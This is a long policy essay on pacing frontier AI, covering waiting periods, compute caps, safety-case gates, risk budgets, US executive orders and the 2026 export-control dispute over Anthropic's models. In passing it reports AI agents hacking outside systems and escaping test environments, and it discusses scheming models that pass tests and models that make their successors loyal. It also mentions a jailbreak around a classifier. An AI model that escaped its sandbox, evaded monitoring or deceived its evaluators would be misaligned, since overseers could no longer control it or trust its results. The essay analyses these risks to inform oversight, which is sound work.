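The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule works in the same way but is longer and also covers models that merely assist with AI research. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies could exploit them. Besides slowing progress, the rule would delay the point at which a model has both the ability and the opportunity to sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

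How far behind the frontier the researchers would be depends on how often the company finishes a stronger model:

| Length of wait | New model every three months | New model every two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | One generation behind for two weeks in each quarter | One generation behind |
| 60 days | One generation behind for two months in each quarter | Four or five behind |
| 90 days | One generation behind almost all the time | Six or seven behind |
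| Nine months | Three generations behind | Nineteen or twenty behind |

A fixed wait therefore slows fast progress much more than slow progress. Amodei calls it "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt AI will speed up research very much have little reason to object, since they would expect the rule to have little effect.

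The right-hand column assumes that every new model triggers the wait. Under Amodei's wording, a company might avoid the wait indefinitely by improving its model in small steps, none "significantly greater" than the last. In estimating the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland calls it generous to assume that the rule would catch every small improvement. To catch gradual improvement, a law would need to measure each new model against the last one that completed the wait, or something similar.

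### A minimum share of compute for customers

Another way to slow research is to leave less computing power for it. The AI Futures Project suggests that frontier companies might have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on answering requests from outside customers. A company with a million chips would then have at most 300,000 left for training runs, experiments and its own AI agents. The group would also reserve some compute for safety research, which in its main example leaves only 5 percent for capabilities research.

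Unlike a waiting period, this rule lets researchers use the newest model on the day it is ready, but they can't run as many copies of it or as many experiments. Sales continue and may grow. A company with too few customers to fill its 70 percent would have to cut prices or leave chips idle, so the public might get cheaper access to AI.

The share would need regular adjustment. If the company in the example tripled its chips to three million, the remaining 30 percent would be 900,000, almost as many as the one million it had before. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure frontier capabilities and change the percentages when progress is too fast or too slow.

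A fixed share also causes most of its delay early, when models are still relatively weak. The group considers this a drawback because it would rather slow progress later, when going too fast is more dangerous and AI can do more of the safety work. Gradually raising the customers' share might correct this, but regulators would have to know roughly how far along AI development was. A model-age limit, by contrast, allows faster progress early on and slows it more at high capability levels.

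### What Anthropic has done without a law

For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Safety and security staff can use it immediately. Amodei calls the wait an experiment.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. He will extend the delay if progress by January is not good enough. In the meantime, the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff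 from capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be substantial for Anthropic's commercial position, but it matters less for the pace of research, since the company can keep refining and selling existing models and run experiments for the delayed one.

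StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement to the forum LessWrong under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement. The staff transfers are harder to dismiss as routine, because people who move to security work are no longer building the next model.

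### Are these steps far too small?

After the September essay, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. He wrote that the only sensible thing to do was to stop the car. When the November essay appeared, Häggström (2026) decided in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he had been too generous and should have said 85 km/h rather than 50.

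Häggström supposes that it takes six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to reach AI that the company can no longer stop, and that nothing happens during each 14-day wait. The six waits then add up to 84 days, or less than three months. He considers both assumptions favourable to Anthropic.

The same method gives 360 days for the waiting period that Amodei wants in law if it lasts 60 days per generation, and 540 days if it lasts 90. That would just about reach the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. But research continues during the wait, so the true figures would be lower, and Gould and Bostock's modelling suggests much lower. Häggström's objection therefore holds against the 14-day wait, and at least partly against the longer one.

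Amodei describes the 14-day wait as "a first small step" towards a speed limit and says that Anthropic may lengthen it. He argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Lifland, who wants development to stop, still calls the commitment "non-negligible" and thinks it is good practice for a longer wait. Fourteen days is probably long enough for a company that has never kept its best model away from its researchers to find out which jobs are hard to classify and which staff try to get around the rule.

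Häggström also asks why Anthropic won't adopt 60 days by itself. He believes a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei's answer is that if every company slows down together, none loses its commercial position and the United States keeps its lead.

A commenter on LessWrong made a rougher version of the case with numbers. If Anthropic thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it builds the technology quickly, and only a 60 percent chance when a rival does, then it should expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. The argument depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals, which a company in its position would be tempted to believe. It is also a better explanation of why Anthropic doesn't stop than of why the wait is 14 days rather than 30.

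### Slowing down only after a warning

IFP thinks nobody should slow AI lightly, because faster progress could bring economic growth and new cures. It is also unsure how much automated research will speed up progress, or how dangerous that would be. It therefore proposes pacing research only under certain conditions. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and, after careful analysis, set thresholds for them. Companies could move at any speed as long as research stayed below those thresholds.

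If research crossed a threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff out of the dangerous activity. Companies could use them instead to serve customers, build new applications, or do research that would make further automation safer. That research could improve the models or prepare society for them, for example with better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

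Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does now. IFP illustrates this with the release of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was a big advance in hacking ability. Keeping jumps of that size from happening every day would leave plenty of room for progress. Until a threshold was crossed, the plan would do nothing for people who already find today's pace too fast, and it might not do much for them afterwards.

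The plan has political appeal because people can support it without agreeing on how fast AI research will advance. Someone who expects research to accelerate dramatically and someone who expects the current trend to continue can accept the same threshold, because the second person doesn't think anyone will reach it. IFP also worries that without such a plan, a frightened public will demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

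IFP has not set the thresholds or said which activities they should cover. It asks how long policymakers would have to act if capabilities keep growing exponentially, but gives no answer. Thresholds are of little use if officials learn months later that a company has crossed one. For now IFP recommends 23 preparatory measures, which it chose partly because they would be worth having even if the risks never appear. They include public reporting on how far companies have automated their research, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that would write guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities.

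Amodei would probably say that the warning has already come, and point to faster research since the summer and a swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face. Without an agreed threshold, nobody can show that he is wrong, but he also can't use the plan to slow anyone down.

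## Making release and internal use depend on evidence of safety

The speed of AI development is only a rough guide to its danger. A company could build a much stronger model carefully, or a slightly better one recklessly, and a speed limit would hold back the careful company more. If release and internal use depend on evidence of safety instead, a company with good evidence can continue at full speed.

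The AI Futures Project, which designed several of the speed limits described above, thinks a well-run gate would be better than any of them. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model itself. A cap on research compute would let the company keep using that model for any research that fit under the cap, whereas a gate would require the company to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem. A gate would also give companies a reason to choose safer designs that cost more, such as models whose reasoning people can read. More of the delay would also come late, which the group prefers.

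In theory, risk can fall even without a delay in capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. When the company moves compute from customers to safety research, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. Those figures depend heavily on how much the extra compute improves safety, which nobody knows. Still, under a rule that measured only speed, the company would get no credit for the reduction in risk.

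### What a safety case contains

The evidence would usually take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. It starts with a specific claim, for example that the company can use a certain model for its own research over the next three months without losing control of it. The company might then argue that the model isn't capable of escaping, that monitoring would catch it if it tried, or that it has no inclination to try. Tests of the model's abilities could support the first argument. The third is much harder to support, because a model that wanted to escape would have a reason to behave well in tests.

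The AI Futures Project wants assessments to cover how a company would handle future problems as well as past good behaviour, since a single failure might be irreversible. A company would need a plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and another for catching a model trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. It would also have to show that its staff would follow these plans, perhaps by naming the person with the authority to withdraw a model.

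Under the group's proposal, the government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the risk from the company over a set future period, and the government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company. Averaging limits the effect of one careless or friendly assessor, but it doesn't help much if all the assessors rely on the same inadequate tests.

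Google would prefer an industry-backed body under federal supervision that verifies voluntary safety audits, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

### A gate on release doesn't slow research

Suppose a company finishes a model in January, and reviewers don't accept its safety case until July. If the company needs that approval only for public release, its researchers can use the model internally from January. If they finish a new model every three months, they would have two successors by the time the reviewers accept the first, each built with help from the one before.

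The company would lose some sales in the meantime, which might make the next training run harder to pay for. But it could also give its researchers the chips it would have used to serve the new model to customers. A release gate could therefore slightly slow or speed up research, which makes it a poor way to give safety researchers more time, though it can still protect the public from misuse.

Checking safety only at release is also too late to prevent some accidents, because models can cause harm during testing. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents.

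A gate on internal deployment would apply earlier and would slow capabilities whenever evidence of safety was lacking. It still might not have prevented these incidents, because companies have to test a model to get the evidence for its safety case. A gate therefore needs rules about how companies run the tests, and preferably an assessment before training starts. These earlier stages are harder to monitor, because a regulator can easily see whether a company is selling a model, but not whether it is training one or using one internally.

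### A risk budget of one percent a month

The AI Futures Project suggests the government could set a maximum level of risk and leave each company to decide how to stay below it. Its example is a limit of roughly 1 percent per company per month on the risk of an irreversible AI takeover.

The example covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The group assumes that there are three frontier companies, and that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75 percent chance of takeover. It also assumes that good regulation could cut that risk to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

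Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries a 1 percent risk, the chance of getting through all of them is 0.99⁵⁴, or about 58 percent. The combined risk is then about 42 percent, close to the 40 percent target. At full speed, the same method gives an average risk of about 2.5 percent per company per month, so companies would have to cut their monthly risk by more than half to stay within the budget.

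The 18-month period assumes that companies work at full speed. Companies that slowed down to stay within the budget would take longer, and each extra month would use up another 1 percent per company. The table shows the combined risk over 18 months and over 30 months, which allows for a year's delay.

| Risk per company per month | Three companies, 18 months | Three companies, 30 months |
|---|---|---|
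| 0.1% | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 24% | 36% |
| 1% | 42% | 60% |
| 2% | 66% | 84% |

To keep the total near 40 percent over 30 months, the government would have to lower the monthly limit to a little under 0.6 percent. A budget for the whole period would avoid this problem, but someone would have to divide it among the companies and guess how long the period will last. The AI Futures Project expects the early months to be less dangerous than later months, so it would set the maximum for any single month above the 1 percent average.

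The table also shows how much the rule depends on the assessors' accuracy. If they report 1 percent when the true figure is 2, the combined risk over 18 months would be 66 percent even if every company obeyed the rule. If the true figure is 0.1 percent, the rule would hold companies back for very little benefit. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The group would prefer an early sign, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, because governments might no longer be able to intervene by the time a later sign appeared.

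The AI Futures Project admits that its limit of one percent a month is enormously high. It compares the limit with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The limit is roughly 14,000 times that rate, and the failure would be far worse than a plane crash. The group chose its target by asking what the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China, and would tighten it if China regulated too. That may be a sensible way to choose among bad options, but a company that met the target would only have shown that its risk was as low as competition with China allowed, which is far from what most people would call safe.

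### The June order and the September accord

No US federal rule in 2026 resembles a risk budget. The closest thing to a federal gate is a voluntary review that President Trump created by executive order on 2 June (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). A developer can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

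Officials cannot use the review to block a release, because the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. If they found something alarming on day 29, they would have to persuade the company to wait or find another law to use. The 30 days also run up to the planned release, and the company can use the model in its own research throughout.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria look narrow for this purpose, because a model that deceived its developers but was only moderately good at hacking might never qualify for review.

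Officials finished the detailed framework in August. 高 reports that it covers only closed models, so developers of open-weight models are exempt for now, and that the White House shared the details only with companies that attended a meeting on 4 August. The White House had still not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan (2026) objects in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies have read the rules while most open-source developers have not. Secrecy may be reasonable for the test questions, because companies could otherwise train their models to answer them. It is harder to justify for the rules, because without them outsiders cannot tell whether passing the review means anything.

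The word "voluntary" may also be misleading. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a national security risk. The government had already used an export-control order against two Anthropic models in June. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request to a few partners, each approved by officials. So the government can stop a release when it wants to, but it does so outside the review process and without a published safety standard.

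On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, and to stop them from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
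3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers training, which the June review doesn't control, but it creates no regulatory requirements. None of the four layers gives anyone outside the company the power to stop a model. An auditor can report that the controls are failing, but the board decides whether to withdraw the model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed the accord but described it as only "a start".

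On the day of the signing, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The new layers of oversight would have made such warnings harder to ignore, because an outside auditor and a board committee would also have seen the problem, though they might not have acted on it.

### OpenAI pauses its own training

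A company can also pause development voluntarily. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow development and paused training of its most capable models. Pausing training goes further than delaying a release, because it also delays when the company's researchers can use a stronger model. Basu reports that Altman also said OpenAI would put off its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

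But the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could end it at any time, whatever the evidence showed. A company with less money or a closer competitor might never have paused.

### Giving the government the power to block a model

In his November outline for a law, Amodei proposes letting the government block internal training and internal use, as well as commercial releases, when they pose an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". He also wants risk assessments, which the government could judge before release.

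Senators had already considered something similar. In September, negotiators were working on a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Florida instead asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

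Existing law probably isn't a good substitute for a new statute. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that nobody has ever used laws such as the Defense Production Act to slow a technology. Congress wrote that act to increase factory production. Even if the courts accepted the new use, the commenter added, writing a regulation routinely takes 12 to 24 months, and a single judge could then suspend it while companies challenged it. Companies could train several generations of models in that time.

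A power that depends on judgement is also easy to abuse. A compute cap applies equally to every frontier company, whereas a hostile government could reject one company's safety case and accept a rival's without anyone being able to prove bias. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because Amodei is, in Basu's words, a "MAGA bogeyman". The proposed administrative process would help, because officials would have to give reasons that a company could challenge. But Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so poor. He supports the power anyway, because he trusts the companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

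### Is the evidence good enough?

Outside assessors already examine some AI companies, but they don't yet produce the numerical risk estimates that a risk budget needs. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's report on the risks at frontier companies contains none.

Even a favourable assessment might not be worth much if assessors judge a company's models to be probably safe mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm.

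This would be an uncomfortable reassurance, because the argument that a model is too limited to be dangerous gets weaker with each new model. A developer that passed a gate with this argument in July would soon need a different one.

The assessors might also doubt that the company's tests would detect a higher risk if there were one. They could then say the models are probably safe, but they could not confidently rule out misalignment.

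Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is secretly pursuing its own goals. To lower that estimate to 1 percent, the assessor needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely to come from a trustworthy model as from a scheming one. A clean test result is much weaker evidence than that if a scheming model would also pass the test nine times out of ten.

By December, the AI Futures Project had turned against gates as the immediate policy. Lifland cited a recent post from the group, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, to explain why he prefers caps on research compute to Amodei's plan for blocking models. In the summer, the group had warned that companies would press assessors to call their models safe and that a badly run gate could crowd out rules that are harder to game. It also worried that companies would concentrate on keeping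 next month's risk low and neglect research that takes years. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose how they use their compute, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and then move compute away from capabilities research. An auditor can use records to check a reported share of compute, but not to check whether a risk was really 1 percent.

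Amodei is right that blocking models gives companies a reason to make them safer, but the incentive works only if assessors can tell real improvements from apparent ones. For now, assessors can probably recognise a clearly bad model, such as one that deceives people in ordinary tests, but they have much more trouble showing that a model with good test results is safe.

How strict a gate is therefore depends on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose assessors conclude that a model is "probably safe". The company could continue under a rule that blocks only models they think are probably dangerous, but a rule that requires them to confidently rule out misalignment would stop the company and turn the gate into a pause with no end date.

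## Limiting who may use a model

A company that can't show a model is safe for everyone may still be able to show that it is safe for some people. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineers who maintain a bank's systems and anyone who wants to break into them, so it makes sense to restrict who can use it.

The best argument for limiting who may use a model is that it can give defenders a new capability before attackers get it. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in a hospital's software in an hour, and the supplier needs three months to repair it. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have three months to exploit the flaw. Giving the supplier access three months early lets it repair the flaw before attackers can use the model to find it. This doesn't require anyone to stop training models, and the public still gets the model eventually.

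This reasoning suits cyberattacks because engineers can often repair software within months. It is weaker for biological weapons, since developing a vaccine and giving it to everyone usually takes much longer. It fails when the danger comes from the model itself. No customer asked OpenAI's agents to hack Hugging Face, so a list of approved customers would not have stopped them.

### How developers keep people out

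Every access restriction depends on withholding the weights. As long as customers can use a model only through the developer's servers, the developer can release it in stages, first to named partners and later to everyone else.

A developer can also sell the public a version that refuses dangerous requests. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and only trusted partners may use it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the main safeguard, a set of smaller AI systems called classifiers that screen for harmful requests. When they block a request, an older model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers too cautious, so that a user who gets slightly past them will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic thinks no developer can make a model completely immune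 to "jailbreaks", or ways of getting around the safeguards.

Checking users' identities is difficult. A developer can guess a user's country from the internet connection but needs documents to confirm their nationality. Many requests also come from software rather than directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that a limit on foreign nationals could cover internal tools and autonomous agents that call a model in the background. If an American retailer builds Fable 5 into its sales software, Anthropic sees requests from one corporate account and can't tell which of the retailer's employees are Canadian, so the retailer would have to check.

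Determined opponents can lie about who they are. According to a November 2026 report by the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. A nationality rule may therefore be better at stopping the retailer's Canadian employee than at stopping a foreign intelligence service.

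### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, call it the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, so it gave the model only to trusted defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

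The count is large, but it comes from Anthropic and covers vulnerabilities the partners found, whether or not anyone has fixed them. It also doesn't show how many the partners would have found with older models.

The head start lasted about five months, because by September the Chinese company Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete exploits by itself. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in describing GLM-5.3 as reckless, but the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation also called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* reports that an earlier US–UK government analysis put top Chinese models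 significantly behind the best American ones at hacking, so the gap seems to have narrowed quickly.

Five months would be enough for the hospital in the example to deal with any flaw that its supplier found in the first two months. A flaw found at the end of the fourth month would stay open for two months after attackers got a similar model. That is still much better than giving everyone Mythos Preview in April, and Anthropic lost little from the restriction apart from some sales.

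### The June 2026 order

The US government's restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was much less orderly. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

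Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes Sacks as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic considered the vulnerabilities minor and said other public models could find them too.

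On Friday 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to give any foreign national access to either model, whether in the United States or abroad. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models would remain available.

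The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the vetted defenders who are supposed to benefit from an access restriction. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and talks continued almost daily.

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Four days later he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports, and Fable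 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

| Dates | Fable 5 customers | Mythos 5 customers | Models open to Anthropic's foreign staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public | A few Glasswing partners | Both |
| 12–26 June | Nobody | Nobody | Neither |
| 26–30 June | Nobody | More than 100 US institutions | Mythos 5 |
| From 1 July | The public | A set of US organisations, with talks on adding others | Both |

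Between 26 and 30 June, Anthropic's foreign employees could therefore use the model with fewer safeguards but not the one with more, which makes little sense as a security measure.

It isn't clear that the order kept anything important from attackers. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The government could reasonably reply that someone had got around the safeguards within days of the launch, and that the next jailbreak might expose everything Mythos 5 could do. But that worry applies to any strong model that relies on safeguards, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities.

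The dispute led Anthropic to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. After Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic continued to consult the government about which other partners, at home and abroad, could have Mythos 5. Officials had worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Semafor reported that European officials and other American allies had expressed frustration at depending on decisions in Washington.

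### Training and Anthropic's foreign staff

The licence requirement applied to the export, reexport and transfer of two finished models, so it did not cover training a successor. It also did not limit Anthropic's chips or experiments, and the company's American researchers could have started training a stronger model that same Friday evening.

The control also restricted the company's own foreign researchers. Under the "deemed export" rule, Rozenshtein explains, a company that shares controlled technology with a foreigner working in California has legally exported it to that person's home country. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign, so an engineer with a green card could keep using Mythos 5 while a colleague on a work visa could not. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might shut out some of the people needed to fix the jailbreak.

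The order worked like a two-week waiting period for those employees. Unlike the 14-day wait that Anthropic later adopted, the order made no exception for safety and security staff and selected people by nationality rather than by their work. If it slowed Anthropic's research at all, it probably slowed safety research too.

If the order had lasted longer, it could have had a larger effect by driving researchers away. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Gary Marcus predicted the order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. That would slow American companies and speed up Chinese ones. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff after two weeks, probably too soon for many people to have moved to another country.

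### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

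Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

1. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
2. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

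The second ground fits the fear that Chinese or Russian spies would use Mythos 5 for hacking, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian software developer should need a licence.

Both grounds also assume that the company is exporting something. When a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and returns an answer, but the customer never receives the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export-control office concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January, the House of Representatives had also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department regulate remote access to controlled technology. The House had little reason to pass it if the department already had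 this power. The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June.

The government's best reply is that a customer could copy a model through distillation, so access might be a slow way of handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers controlled technology. The comparison is good for now, but it will be less convincing if distillation gets much easier.

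The essay accepts that giving employees direct access to the weights probably does count as a release of technology. So the order's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's own foreign researchers and weakest for its foreign customers, although the government said it was worried about the customers.

Legion, which makes litigation software and employs developers in Canada, challenged the order in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to AI models in the cloud, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane, so the question remained unsettled.

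The government may not need a ruling, because a company that receives such a letter on a Friday evening will probably obey it before considering a lawsuit. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control office, told a House committee in July that the letter had required no formal approval from the State, Defense or Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) also quotes his warning that companies now know the office has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary review that Trump created in June.

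### Once the weights are public

None of these tools works on a model that anyone can download. House chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar compare Chinese open-weight models to the network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American phone companies. Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

They expect AI models to be even harder to remove. An inspector can find a radio on a cell tower, but a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product without saying where it came from. Another company can then build that product into its own. Even after someone finds the model, replacing it can take months of work. The chairmen's main examples of American companies that use Chinese models are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley,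 2026) reports that the companies have used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory.

Safeguards don't last either. The chairmen write that someone could strip them from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute.

The chairmen also cite breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy of the model, neither DeepSeek nor any government could have switched it off.

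Several of the report's 12 recommendations restrict buyers, for example by barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Another would require an AI "bill of materials", presumably a list of the models inside a product. These measures would help Americans find out which models they are running and depend less on China, but they would not stop a criminal from downloading the same models.

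The chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative to compete with the Chinese models. That could work well commercially, but it might make the misuse problem worse, because a strong American model would spread as widely as the Chinese ones and be equally impossible to recall.

US export law also does little to limit who can use open-weight models. The regulations exempt software that is already widely available, and Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. Perversely, the government can issue an order like the one Anthropic received to a developer that keeps its weights and vets its users, but has little left to restrict when a developer publishes everything.

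Restrictions on American models therefore lose most of their value against misuse once an open-weight model of similar ability appears. One appeared about five months after Mythos Preview. The chairmen warn that it is no longer safe to assume even a six-month gap in cybersecurity. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to its most advanced models. That might delay the next such open-weight model, but people who have already downloaded GLM-5.3 would still have it.

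### Does restricting access slow development?

Anthropic's releases suggest that limiting who may use a model does not pause frontier development. The company restricted Mythos Preview in April, and by June it had launched Mythos 5, which it described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Project Glasswing gave software maintainers several months to prepare, but in that time alignment researchers got another frontier model to understand.

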